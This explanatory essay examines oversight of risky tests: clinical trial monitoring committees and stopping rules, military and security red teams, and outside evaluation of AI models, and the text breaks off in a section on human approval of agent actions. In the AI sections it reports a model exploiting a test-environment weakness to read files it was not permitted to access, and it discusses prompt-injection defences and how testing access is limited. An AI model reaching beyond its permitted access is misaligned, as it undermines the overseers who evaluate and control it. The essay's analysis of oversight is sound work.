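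A typical meeting has two parts. The sponsor and investigators may attend the *open session*, which covers matters such as recruitment, missing data and how many patients have dropped out. They leave before the *closed session*, in which the committee compares the treatment groups with only the statistician who prepared the figures present. Labelling the groups A and B doesn't make the figures safe to share. If 40 people have died in group A and 12 in group B, most people could guess that the sponsor hopes its own treatment is B.

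The committee then sends its recommendation to the sponsor or the steering committee. It usually recommends continuing, which it can do in a single sentence. It may also recommend stopping, pausing enrolment, lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk or telling participants about a new danger. If the committee recommends a change, the FDA advises it to explain why while revealing as few of the results as possible, because the sponsor might reject the recommendation and continue the trial.

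Committees cannot be completely detached from the research they monitor. The people best able to interpret an unusual side effect have often worked with the sponsor, or with others in the same small field, so a strict definition of independence would exclude them. The FDA's solution is to let the sponsor and investigators explain the trial to the committee without voting or seeing how the groups compare.

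### Who makes the final decision?

A data monitoring committee generally cannot stop a trial itself. Under the FDA's draft guidance, it makes recommendations and the sponsor decides. *The rationale and study design of two phase II trials* describes Boehringer Ingelheim's tests of a liver drug. These trials have no steering committee, and the monitoring committee makes its recommendations to the sponsor.

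*Study Protocol for Better Evidence for Selecting Transplant Fluids (BEST-Fluids)* (Collins, Fahim and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial comparing two intravenous fluids in 800 kidney-transplant patients. Its monitoring board meets about every six months and has no formal statistical guidelines for stopping early. Under the board's charter, the investigators alone decide whether to change or stop the trial. Two lead investigators chair the steering committee that receives the board's advice. This arrangement is easier to defend than it would be for a new drug, because hospitals already used both fluids routinely.

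CAIRO6, a Dutch trial of chemotherapy given before and after surgery for bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen, also leaves the decision with its steering committee. But *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC* (Rovers, Bakkers and colleagues, 2019) describes two further safeguards. The trial's first phase had explicit stopping rules. It would end after 80 patients if fewer than half of those assigned to chemotherapy had completed the surgery, or if their rate of major complications was at least 20% higher than the other group's. The steering committee must also send the monitoring committee's reports to the ethics committee and report any advice it doesn't follow.

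An ethics committee can withdraw its approval of a trial, and a regulator such as the FDA can suspend one, so an advisory committee may have considerable influence if these bodies learn what it recommended. A duty to report the recommendation to an outside body probably matters more than whether the committee's charter uses the word "advise" or "decide". The Pentagon test director's duty to report to Congress works in a similar way.

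CAIRO6 also shows how hard it is to remove every stake in whether a trial continues. Its protocol describes the three members of the monitoring committee as independent and free of competing interests, but it also entitles them to authorship of the trial's papers. This stake is small because a trial that stops early can still be published. It would be larger if the members expected a completed trial to appear in a better journal.

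The people who receive the monitoring committee's advice can be independent too. In *Early use of levosimendan to improve survival and neurological outcomes*, De, Xu and colleagues (2026) plan to give a heart drug or a placebo to 60 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. The monitoring committee will review safety each time another 15 patients complete 30 days of follow-up. It will send its recommendations to a steering committee of outside experts, which will make the final decision. The lead investigators will handle daily management on a separate committee.

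A sponsor can also influence the advice before it becomes official. In the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large American trials that included tests of hormone therapy after menopause, staff of the government sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, attended the monitoring board's meetings and saw the interim results. Ellenberg reports that the institute would not let the board discuss its recommendations without staff present, and at times pressed it over what to recommend. Many outside experts depend on grants from the institute's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so they may hesitate to press advice that NIH staff dislike. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions. Commercial sponsors had accepted such limits earlier, perhaps because their stake in the results was obvious.

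One reason to leave the final decision with the sponsor is that it is legally responsible for the trial. The sponsor may also have information from other studies that a part-time committee lacks, and it can be more cautious than its advisers. In 2004, for example, the NIH ended the Women's Health Initiative's trial of oestrogen alone after the monitoring board failed to agree on whether to stop it.

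### How much evidence is enough?

Even if a drug does nothing, chance will produce some difference between the two groups, and the *standard error* measures how large such differences typically are. When the drug does nothing, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, occurs 5% of the time. By convention, researchers call such a result statistically significant.

A threshold of 1.96 standard errors limits false positives to 5% only if the committee looks at the results once. If it looks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time the difference exceeds that threshold, it will declare a difference in about 14% of trials of a useless drug. The rate would be about 23% if each look used entirely new patients, but it is lower because each look includes the earlier patients. Anyone who wants a positive result can make one more likely by looking more often,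 without altering any data.

During the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians developed *stopping boundaries* to solve this problem. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same threshold at every look at the data, and that threshold is stricter than the one for a single look. With five looks, it is about 2.41 standard errors. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 boundary starts very high and falls as the trial goes on. Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

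The table applies the O'Brien-Fleming boundary to an imaginary trial with 1,000 patients, half of them on the new drug. The committee reviews the results after every 200 patients, and about 20% of all patients die.

| Look | Patients so far | Standard errors needed | Difference in death rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 26 percentage points |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 13 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 8.6 |
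| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 5.2 |

In this example, every row requires about 26 fewer deaths in one group than in the other. That might mean 7 deaths against 33 at the first look, which would be extraordinary, and 87 against 113 at the last. The final threshold of 2.04 is only slightly above the usual 1.96, so the committee can look four times during the trial without making success at the end much harder. This is one reason the method became popular.

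Committees can't always meet on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how to decide in advance how fast a trial can use up its permitted 5% error rate. The committee can then review the data at an unplanned time and calculate the correct stopping boundary for the data collected so far.

A simpler approach is to require very strong evidence at every interim look. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)* (Al-Shahi Salman, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a British trial of drugs such as aspirin in people who had survived a brain haemorrhage. The trial's committee held that a difference of at least three standard errors in a major outcome might be needed to justify stopping. Chance alone produces a difference that large only 0.27% of the time, so even ten looks would add at most 2.7 percentage points to the false-positive rate. The committee therefore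 didn't need a fixed schedule of looks. To stop the trial, it also had to believe that the evidence would change how doctors treated patients.

Committees treat boundaries as guidelines. If a drug's results cross the boundary for benefit just as an unexpected side effect appears, the committee may need more data to decide whether the drug does more good than harm. But Ellenberg argues that members shouldn't ignore a boundary just because the result seems too good to be true. If they wouldn't believe a result that large, they should have asked for a stricter boundary before the trial began. NASA's Mulloy made a similar complaint when Thiokol proposed a temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

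A committee may also recommend stopping for *futility*, when the results are so disappointing that the trial is very unlikely to succeed. This spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work and saves money for other research. But the committee risks abandoning a useful treatment whose early results were poor by chance.

### Does early stopping exaggerate the benefit?

A stopping boundary prevents most false claims that a drug works, but it can't prevent exaggerated claims about how well it works. A trial can stop early for benefit only if the observed effect is large, so it tends to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. Suppose the drug in the imaginary trial really lowers the death rate by ten percentage points. Only about one in 400 such trials would cross the boundary at the first look, and the observed reduction in those trials would be at least 26 points.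 Nearly a quarter would cross at the second look, with an observed reduction of at least 13 points.

Dirk Bassler and colleagues tried to measure this exaggeration in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, published in *JAMA* in 2010. They compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that studied the same questions but did not stop early for benefit. On average, the relative risk (the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group) was 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, trials that stopped early would typically report a cut of about 43%. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other relevant events, and it remained even when trials had a formal stopping rule.

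Critics replied that this comparison overstates the problem. When several trials test the same drug, those with lucky early results stop while the unlucky ones continue. Bassler's method therefore compared trials whose results were too favourable with trials whose results were somewhat too unfavourable. According to Ellenberg, the critics consider the bias small and say statisticians can correct it. The critics also questioned whether it is ethical to continue a trial of a proven life-saving treatment to estimate its effect a little more precisely.

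The critics have a good point about the average of all trials, but a doctor reading about a single small trial that stopped early should still expect the true benefit to be smaller than reported. Stopping early also ends the comparison that could have revealed rare side effects or shown how long the benefit lasts. The FDA advises committees and sponsors to consider this loss of evidence before they stop a trial for benefit.

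The drawbacks of stopping a trial early matter here because a sponsor's financial interest doesn't always favour continuing. The test driver's employer wants the run to finish, but a drug company may want its trial to continue when interim results are poor and to stop when they are good, so that it can apply for approval and start selling the drug. A rule that only made stopping easier would give such a company another way to act on that interest.

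### Why less evidence is enough to stop for harm

The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. In the imaginary trial, a committee might require 26 fewer deaths among treated patients at the first look to stop for benefit, but only 11 or 12 more deaths, a difference of about two standard errors, to stop for harm.

The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the committee wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may give a useless or dangerous drug to thousands of people, and few researchers may be willing to repeat the trial. If it wrongly stops a trial for harm, patients lose a drug that might have helped them, but they can still have the existing treatment, and researchers may be able to test the drug again. The committee also has little reason to wait for proof beyond doubt that an experimental drug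 is harmful. Once the drug is probably harmful, no regulator is likely to approve it, and gathering more evidence would endanger the patients taking it.

This puts the burden of proof on the new drug, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. But a committee that repeatedly checks for harm at a low threshold will sometimes see harm where there is none, just as one that repeatedly checks for benefit will sometimes see a false benefit.

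Sometimes a committee has good reason to ask for more evidence of harm. If a drug appears to prevent deaths but may also damage the liver, the committee needs a fairly precise estimate of the damage to judge whether the drug is worth taking. Stronger evidence is also useful when many people already take the treatment. Millions of women were using hormone therapy when the Women's Health Initiative tested it, and the trial had a specific plan for detecting an increase in breast cancer. The Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of combined hormones in 2002, after about five years, because the increase in breast cancer had crossed the stopping boundary and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The result changed medical practice around the world, and weaker evidence of harm might not have had that effect.

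### Jesse Gelsinger and the unreported reactions

A stopping rule works only if someone reports that the condition for stopping has occurred. Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a rare inherited liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999 he joined an early trial of gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene, mainly to learn what dose people could tolerate. Gelsinger had a severe immune reaction and died four days after the infusion.

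James Wilson directed the university's gene-therapy institute and helped lead the research. He had also founded a company, Genovo, and held equity in it. Genovo helped fund the institute and had rights to some of the institute's discoveries, and the university owned shares in the company too. Wilson did not treat the volunteers himself, but the people who did worked on a project in which both their director and their employer had a financial stake.

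The trial's rules required a halt if volunteers suffered serious toxic effects. According to the US government, some earlier volunteers had liver reactions severe enough to require a halt, but the researchers continued and did not properly report the reactions to the FDA. Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before the infusion was also above the trial's limit. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital each paid just over half a million dollars to settle the government's claims. Neither they nor the researchers admitted wrongdoing.

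Nobody has shown that Wilson's shares caused the failure to stop. The researchers also had scientific reputations to make and years of work invested, and might have behaved the same way without Genovo. But the rule worked only if members of the research team recognised a serious reaction, classified it correctly and reported it, and they could fail at any of these steps, even without meaning to. An outside doctor who received the laboratory results directly could have applied the same rule without a stake in whether the trial continued.

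### The Rennes trial and the next morning's dose

A committee that meets every six months is of little use when someone must decide within hours whether to stop a trial. In January 2016 the French company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug made by the Portuguese company Bial, on healthy volunteers in Rennes. Earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious trouble. Six men in the latest group were taking 50 milligrams a day.

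On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one of the men went to hospital with neurological symptoms. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man's condition worsened, and he died on 17 January. Four of the others also developed neurological symptoms, and some had lasting damage.

France's social affairs inspectorate criticised Biotrial for failing to find out about the man's condition before giving the next dose, for not telling the other volunteers, and for informing the authorities too late. Biotrial disputed the criticism. The staff had no firm diagnosis that morning, and an unrelated illness was possible, but they didn't need to know that the drug was responsible to justify a pause. Suppose that serious injury to the other volunteers would have been 1,000 times as bad as the delay and spoiled data from skipping the morning's dose. The staff should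 have paused if the chance that the dose would injure them was above 0.1%. A healthy man's sudden admission to hospital during a drug trial surely raised the chance above that.

Giving the dose was the default, so the staff could continue without anyone deciding that it was safe. A rule that suspended all dosing whenever a volunteer went to hospital would have changed that default without requiring anyone to diagnose the illness overnight. The FDA recognises that an ordinary monitoring committee may be impractical for a short trial. Where outside oversight is critical, it suggests planning a pause before each dose increase or using an independent monitor who can respond quickly.

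### The monitoring board in the Vioxx trial

In the VIGOR trial, the monitoring board saw more deaths and serious heart problems among patients taking the drug being tested, and decided to let the trial continue. Merck ran the trial in 1999 and 2000, with about 8,000 rheumatoid arthritis patients, to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. The American broadcaster NPR later reported that by November 1999, 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen.

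The two groups were almost equal in size, so the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total number of cases. For 120 cases that is about 11, which makes the difference of 38 about 3.5 standard errors. This would have exceeded even the demanding threshold in RESTART. The board asked for a plan to analyse the heart results but let the trial continue to its planned end a few months later.

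There were arguments for continuing the trial. Vioxx was reducing serious stomach complications by about half, a benefit the board had to weigh against the harm. The trial also had no placebo group, and some researchers thought naproxen might protect the heart, which could make Vioxx look dangerous even if it wasn't. But whatever the explanation, patients taking Vioxx had worse heart results than they would have had on naproxen.

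Ellenberg notes that the board's chair turned out to have significant financial ties to Merck, which led many people to suspect, "fairly or unfairly", that the chair had judged the safety data too leniently. An equally expert chair without those ties might have reached the same conclusion, but nobody can now establish this. Monitoring boards exist partly to prevent such doubts. In 2004 the board monitoring another trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, recommended stopping it because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug within days.

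### The monitors' dispute with AstraZeneca

Monitoring boards normally give their advice in private, but in March 2021 a disagreement between one board and a company became public. AstraZeneca announced on 22 March that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a large trial conducted mainly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board told the company and the US government's infectious-disease institute, which had organised the board, it was concerned about the figure. Within hours, the institute announced that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information. According to press reports, the board wrote that the vaccine was 69% to 74% effective on more recent data and accused the company of choosing the most favourable results.

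AstraZeneca replied that its 79% figure came from a planned interim analysis with a cut-off date of 17 February. Three days after the first announcement, it published a fuller analysis that put effectiveness at 76%. The difference is well within the uncertainty of such estimates. Critics of the institute could fairly argue that a public rebuke over a few percentage points damaged confidence in an effective vaccine.

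The dispute was about how AstraZeneca described its results, not whether to stop a trial, but it shows how a board can challenge a sponsor that has more to gain from a favourable account. The board could send its concerns to a public body that had no shares in AstraZeneca and could publish those concerns. If the board could only have written confidentially to the company, the public would have had to rely on AstraZeneca to correct its own announcement.

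### The current rules

American regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research that enrols patients without their consent. For other trials, the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites studies in which 29% of trial protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 reported using a committee, as did about 40% of a set of trials on the American register. Many of the others were short or low-risk, so these figures don't mean that most trials lacked necessary oversight.

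The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is still its latest final guidance on these committees. A 2024 draft would replace it and covers newer practices, such as having one committee oversee several trials of the same drug. In July 2026 the FDA still listed the draft as neither final nor in effect. Both versions are recommendations that sponsors may depart from.

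Under E6(R3), the main international standard for running clinical trials, a sponsor may set up an independent data monitoring committee to recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry groups, adopted the standard in January 2025. The NIH is seeking comments on an update to its own monitoring policy, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

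## When does a red team stop being independent?

A *red team* is a group assigned to attack a system or plan, or otherwise look for its faults, before a real adversary or an accident exposes them. Unlike a data monitoring committee, which waits for bad results to come in, a red team tries to cause them. The name comes from military exercises in which a red force plays the enemy and a blue force plays the home side. Nuclear sites, airports and AI companies now use red teams too.

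The sponsor of a test usually sets up the red team, and may lose time, money or reputation whenever the team finds a fault. The sponsor can weaken the team through decisions about what it may attack and how, whether the defenders are warned in advance, who judges whether an attack worked, how much time the team gets, and what happens to the findings.

Suppose that 10% of systems have a serious fault, and that an unrestricted red team finds the fault 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 2%. If the sponsor's restrictions cut the team's success rate to 20%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Both teams would report finding no serious faults, so a reader who didn't know about the restrictions would think a fault much less likely than it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not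 mean the risks are low, and that a team's membership and instructions can change what it finds.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the American military tested a new way of fighting, called "rapid decisive operations", in an exercise named Millennium Challenge. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, counted more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations, and the National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. The Blue team played American forces in the year 2007 and used the new concept. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red team, which played a hostile force in the Gulf.

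Van Riper sent his most sensitive messages by courier because he knew Blue could intercept electronic ones. When more American ships arrived and Blue ignored his offers to talk, he attacked the fleet first. OODA Loop, a security news site, puts the fleet at 16 ships. A retired naval officer assessed the simulated missile hits and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. But the control group, which refereed the exercise, ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships.

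Van Riper explains in his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), that the control group based its figure on the ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. A fault in the simulation did prevent Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but when the naval officer removed every hit from those missiles, Blue's losses fell by just one ship.

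Other rules also restricted Red. It could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the organisers lacked the staff to run the game around the clock. By 29 July, the night rules allowed Blue, but not Red, to start fights on land. The exercise director also refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, saying this didn't suit the character Van Riper was playing. Blue fired 117 advanced interceptor missiles, although the military did not expect to have its first 50 until 2008.

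On 29 July the director began sending instructions to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. From then on, the control group increasingly scripted the fighting, usually by working backwards from the outcome it wanted. For example, when Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four defended islands, the control group had Red surrender two of them.

The organisers had practical reasons for much of this. Real troops took part in live events, including a parachute drop, and the simulated war had to match them. If the exercise had ended with the loss of the fleet, thousands of people would have gone home without practising the later stages. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command's spokesman, Captain John Carman, maintained that the exercise had properly validated all the major concepts.

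It was reasonable for the command to put the ships back, but it should not have claimed that the exercise validated the concept. It could have recorded the sinking as a result and then carried on with the training. It later acknowledged that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory, so that victory was no evidence for the concept. The planners had given themselves conflicting tasks from the start. The purpose stated in the exercise directive was to "demonstrate and assess" rapid decisive operations, and the planners could not ensure that Blue reached the final stage, as a demonstration requires, while also leaving it able to lose, as an assessment requires.

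Van Riper was not a neutral witness, because he had commanded the losing side and publicly called the exercise rigged. But he graded the effect of each restriction separately and considered several minor. The Pentagon kept his report secret until 2024, when it released part of it in response to a request made eleven years earlier.

### The guard tests at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon parts and stores enriched uranium. Its guards train against mock attackers, using laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots. Each live test cost $50,000 to $85,000 in the early 2000s, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and used live tests to check selected simulations.

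On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspectors watched the simulations themselves and found that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way.

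The simulations may also have been too pessimistic, so the four wins don't prove that the guards cheated. The inspectors concluded only that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them. But they would probably never have looked into the test without the computer's prediction beforehand. A red team's sponsor could likewise write down the expected result before the test and investigate any surprising success.

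The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, in which guards learned details such as the building and wall the attackers would target. Others said guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over their laser sensors so that they could not be "killed". The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied involvement in the leaks.

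Wackenhut's role was easier to establish. Its staff defended the site in the tests and also helped to plan them, and the Energy Department considered the company's performance when setting its fee. The inspectors recommended stronger barriers between planners and defenders. Armed guards have to know that an attack is only an exercise, so some notice is unavoidable, but they don't need to know which building the attackers will choose.

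The problem returned in 2012, after protesters broke into Y-12 and the government ordered a full inspection. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined how a test of the guards' knowledge had leaked. Government officials had emailed it to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard contractor. It eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid", as *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports. The document's headline identified it as a test key, but the employees said they hadn't noticed. Investigators doubted this explanation but could not disprove it. They also found that the officials had not specifically told the recipient in the email to keep the test secret.

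### The aviation red team

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, created a red team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. The team's four to eight agents secretly tested airport security. The FAA's field offices ran separate tests, in which they put fake bombs in uncluttered bags where X-ray operators could easily see them. They did this partly to be fair to the airlines, which were responsible for screening. The red team hid its devices among other objects, as a terrorist might.

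Bogdan Dzakovic, who led missions for the team from 1995, alleged after the September 2001 attacks that FAA managers had deliberately suppressed its findings to protect the airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, reviewed the results. The Office upheld the core of his complaint, that the FAA's gross mismanagement of the programme had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The inspector general did not find deliberate suppression, and the Special Counsel considered that conclusion reasonable.

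Several incidents that looked like cover-ups had other explanations. In Frankfurt in 1996, the red team planned 60 tests of baggage screening. Screeners missed the first 13 fake bombs, and the team paused to let the airlines improve. The screeners then missed another 18, and the FAA ended the tests. Screeners who caught even one bomb in ten would miss 31 in a row less than 4% of the time, so the remaining 29 tests would have added little. The FAA also wanted this evidence, because it was trying to persuade Congress to pay for better detection machines.

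Dzakovic also objected to an August 1999 instruction for the team to contact local FAA managers before testing explosive-detection machines. The team's manager said agents kept finding the machines out of service when they arrived. The failure rate rose slightly after the change, which suggests that the warnings did little to help screeners. But Dzakovic said that most agents had ignored the instruction and that the test objects had become harder to recognise.

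The clearest failure was in how the FAA handled the red team's findings. The team reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and FAA headquarters sent airlines letters of correction and imposed some fines. But headquarters didn't track whether local airports fixed the problems, and it didn't routinely share its letters with the red team or with the field offices that were supposed to follow up. Managers also didn't regard repeat tests as part of the red team's job, so nobody reliably checked whether repairs had worked.

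Passengers were in much the same danger whether managers hid the findings or neglected them. The remedies differ somewhat, because a tracking system will not stop a manager who wants to suppress a report. A rule requiring managers to answer each finding by a fixed date, with a copy to an outside body, would make findings harder to hide or neglect. Better management might not have prevented the September 2001 attacks, since much of the team's work concerned bombs and the hijackers used knives.

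The new Transportation Security Administration took over airport security and set up a system to track recommendations. It also kept every former member of the red team out of its own covert testing. The Special Counsel objected that the investigation had blamed higher-level managers, not the team. Dzakovic, a former senior member of the team, called his new job "make-work" and filed a retaliation complaint.

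### How much can outside testers of AI models see?

AI companies use red teams to look for harmful or unexpected behaviour before they release a model. They run much of this work themselves and decide which outsiders may join in. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, according to its safety report, *System Card* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. This makes it difficult for readers to check for conflicts of interest.

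A company can also stop inviting a tester. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK government's AI Security Institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic had not explained the decision when the article appeared. The US government had briefly restricted exports of earlier models that summer, so caution about foreign access is one possible reason. The institute had recently published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

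*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. With *black-box* access, testers can send requests to the model and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, and *white-box* access lets testers see all of the model's internal workings. More access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also makes trade secrets or security weaknesses more likely to leak.

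Time matters as much as access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses, but seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer test takes up company staff time and may delay the release, and the company may change the model before testing ends.

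METR, a non-profit evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 to assess how far the model could automate AI research. It ran a few tests of its own to complement other evidence. Much of that evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Using Anthropic's data let METR consider far more evidence in ten days, but any errors in that data could have carried over into its conclusions.

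Training can also give a model something like advance notice of a test. Mythos 5.1 did particularly well on a task that involved training a small language model quickly, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models for similar tasks. OpenAI guards against a related problem in its tests of resistance to misuse by generating half the test prompts with an automated attacker that it did not use in training, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

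Anyone can test a model after its release, but safeguards against misuse may limit what they can test. Claude Fable 5 passed certain sensitive requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Independent organisations then reported that they could not fully evaluate it, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes one benchmark on which the weaker model took over every time. The safeguard may have been worth having, but it made outsiders depend on Anthropic for results from the stronger model.

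### Who judges and publishes the findings?

The company that made a model usually also judges what a worrying result means. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run online influence campaigns. The score fell within the range the company associates with a higher tier of risk, but the company classed the result as inconclusive. It said the test used simulated people and no longer seemed able to distinguish between strong models. Both reasons may be good, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had decided before the test what such a score would mean, because a low score would presumably have counted in the model's favour.

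Outside testers found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic disclosed this and rated it low severity. The rating may be correct, but the company that assigned it also wanted to release the model.

Anthropic published METR's findings, including METR's statement that it had not checked whether the model complied with the thresholds in company policy. METR also said it had used one source that it could not disclose, so readers cannot assess that part of the evidence. Uninvited testers face greater risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose access or receive legal threats, which has led Longpre and others to call for a "safe harbour" to protect evaluators.

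Computer security has more established customs for this. A company that hires people to attack its network usually agrees with them beforehand on what they may touch, when they may publish and what legal protection they will have. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams often lack such agreements and should adopt them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, agree on their access rights before they start work.

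Such agreements protect the testers' work but don't give testers a say in the release. Anthropic says outside evaluators' input "contributes" to its launch decisions, which the company's leaders make.

### The case for in-house teams

Some dangers arise before outsiders normally see a model. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance, which made it risky even for the company's own staff to use. The company therefore introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. An outside group that arrived two weeks before the public release would have been too late to help decide whether staff could use the model.

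In-house testers may also see information that a company won't publish. When Anthropic removed text from a public risk report on its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it let an internal Stress-Testing Team read the removed passages and asked the team whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic planned to ask some outside reviewers too, but an internal team can more easily put the passages in context because it already knows the company's systems.

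In-house teams can also help fix faults quickly. OpenAI uses an automated red-teaming system to train its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in outside material, such as web pages. In its internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. The company also repeats jailbreak attempts from earlier testing to check that fixes still work, which the FAA's managers never reliably did.

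Working so closely with developers has a drawback, however. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or closely related work. One said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places. Another recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In a third case, testers broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, and their furious leaders ordered them to stop.

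Seventeen interviews can't show how common such pressure is, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming. But some of the teams were in a weak position to resist it. One government project had six junior red teamers facing 17 senior engineers, and another project's entire red team was four part-time interns.

Many of those interviewed joined a project only after the system had been built, and some joined just before its release. By then, fixing a serious fault could mean redesigning the product and missing the launch date, so managers had more reason to want the team to find nothing. Bringing the team in during design would make its findings easier to act on, even if it still reported to the same boss.

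## Who can stop a risky test inside an AI company?

A red team can report a fault, but someone else usually decides whether the test or release goes ahead. In an AI company, that person may be an engineer supervising an *AI agent* (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools), a member of the team running an evaluation, or an executive who approves new models. All of them want the work to succeed, but they differ in how much of it they can see and in what they lose by stopping it.

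### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it asks permission before most actions that change anything, so the user can stop any of them with one keypress. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

A 93% approval rate is compatible with perfect oversight as well as with rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do damage. A careful user refuses all 50, plus another 20 because she would rather do the job differently. A careless user refuses 70 at random without reading any of them. Both approve 93% of the requests, but the careless user lets through 46 or 47 of the 50 harmful ones.

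To tell these users apart, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions people approve. It could plant requests that look harmful but do nothing, much as airport software inserts fake threats into X-ray images. Anthropic thinks people pay less attention as they receive more approval requests. This is plausible, since people are bad at monotonous monitoring, but the approval rate alone can't confirm it.

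A user who reads every request still has a reason to approve them, because she started the agent to get something done. Suppose refusing a command takes her one minute, while a bad command would take 50 hours to repair, 49 of them her colleagues'. Her company should want her to refuse whenever the risk is above about 0.03%. If she counts only her own hour of repairs, she will refuse only above about 1.7%, a threshold fifty times as high.

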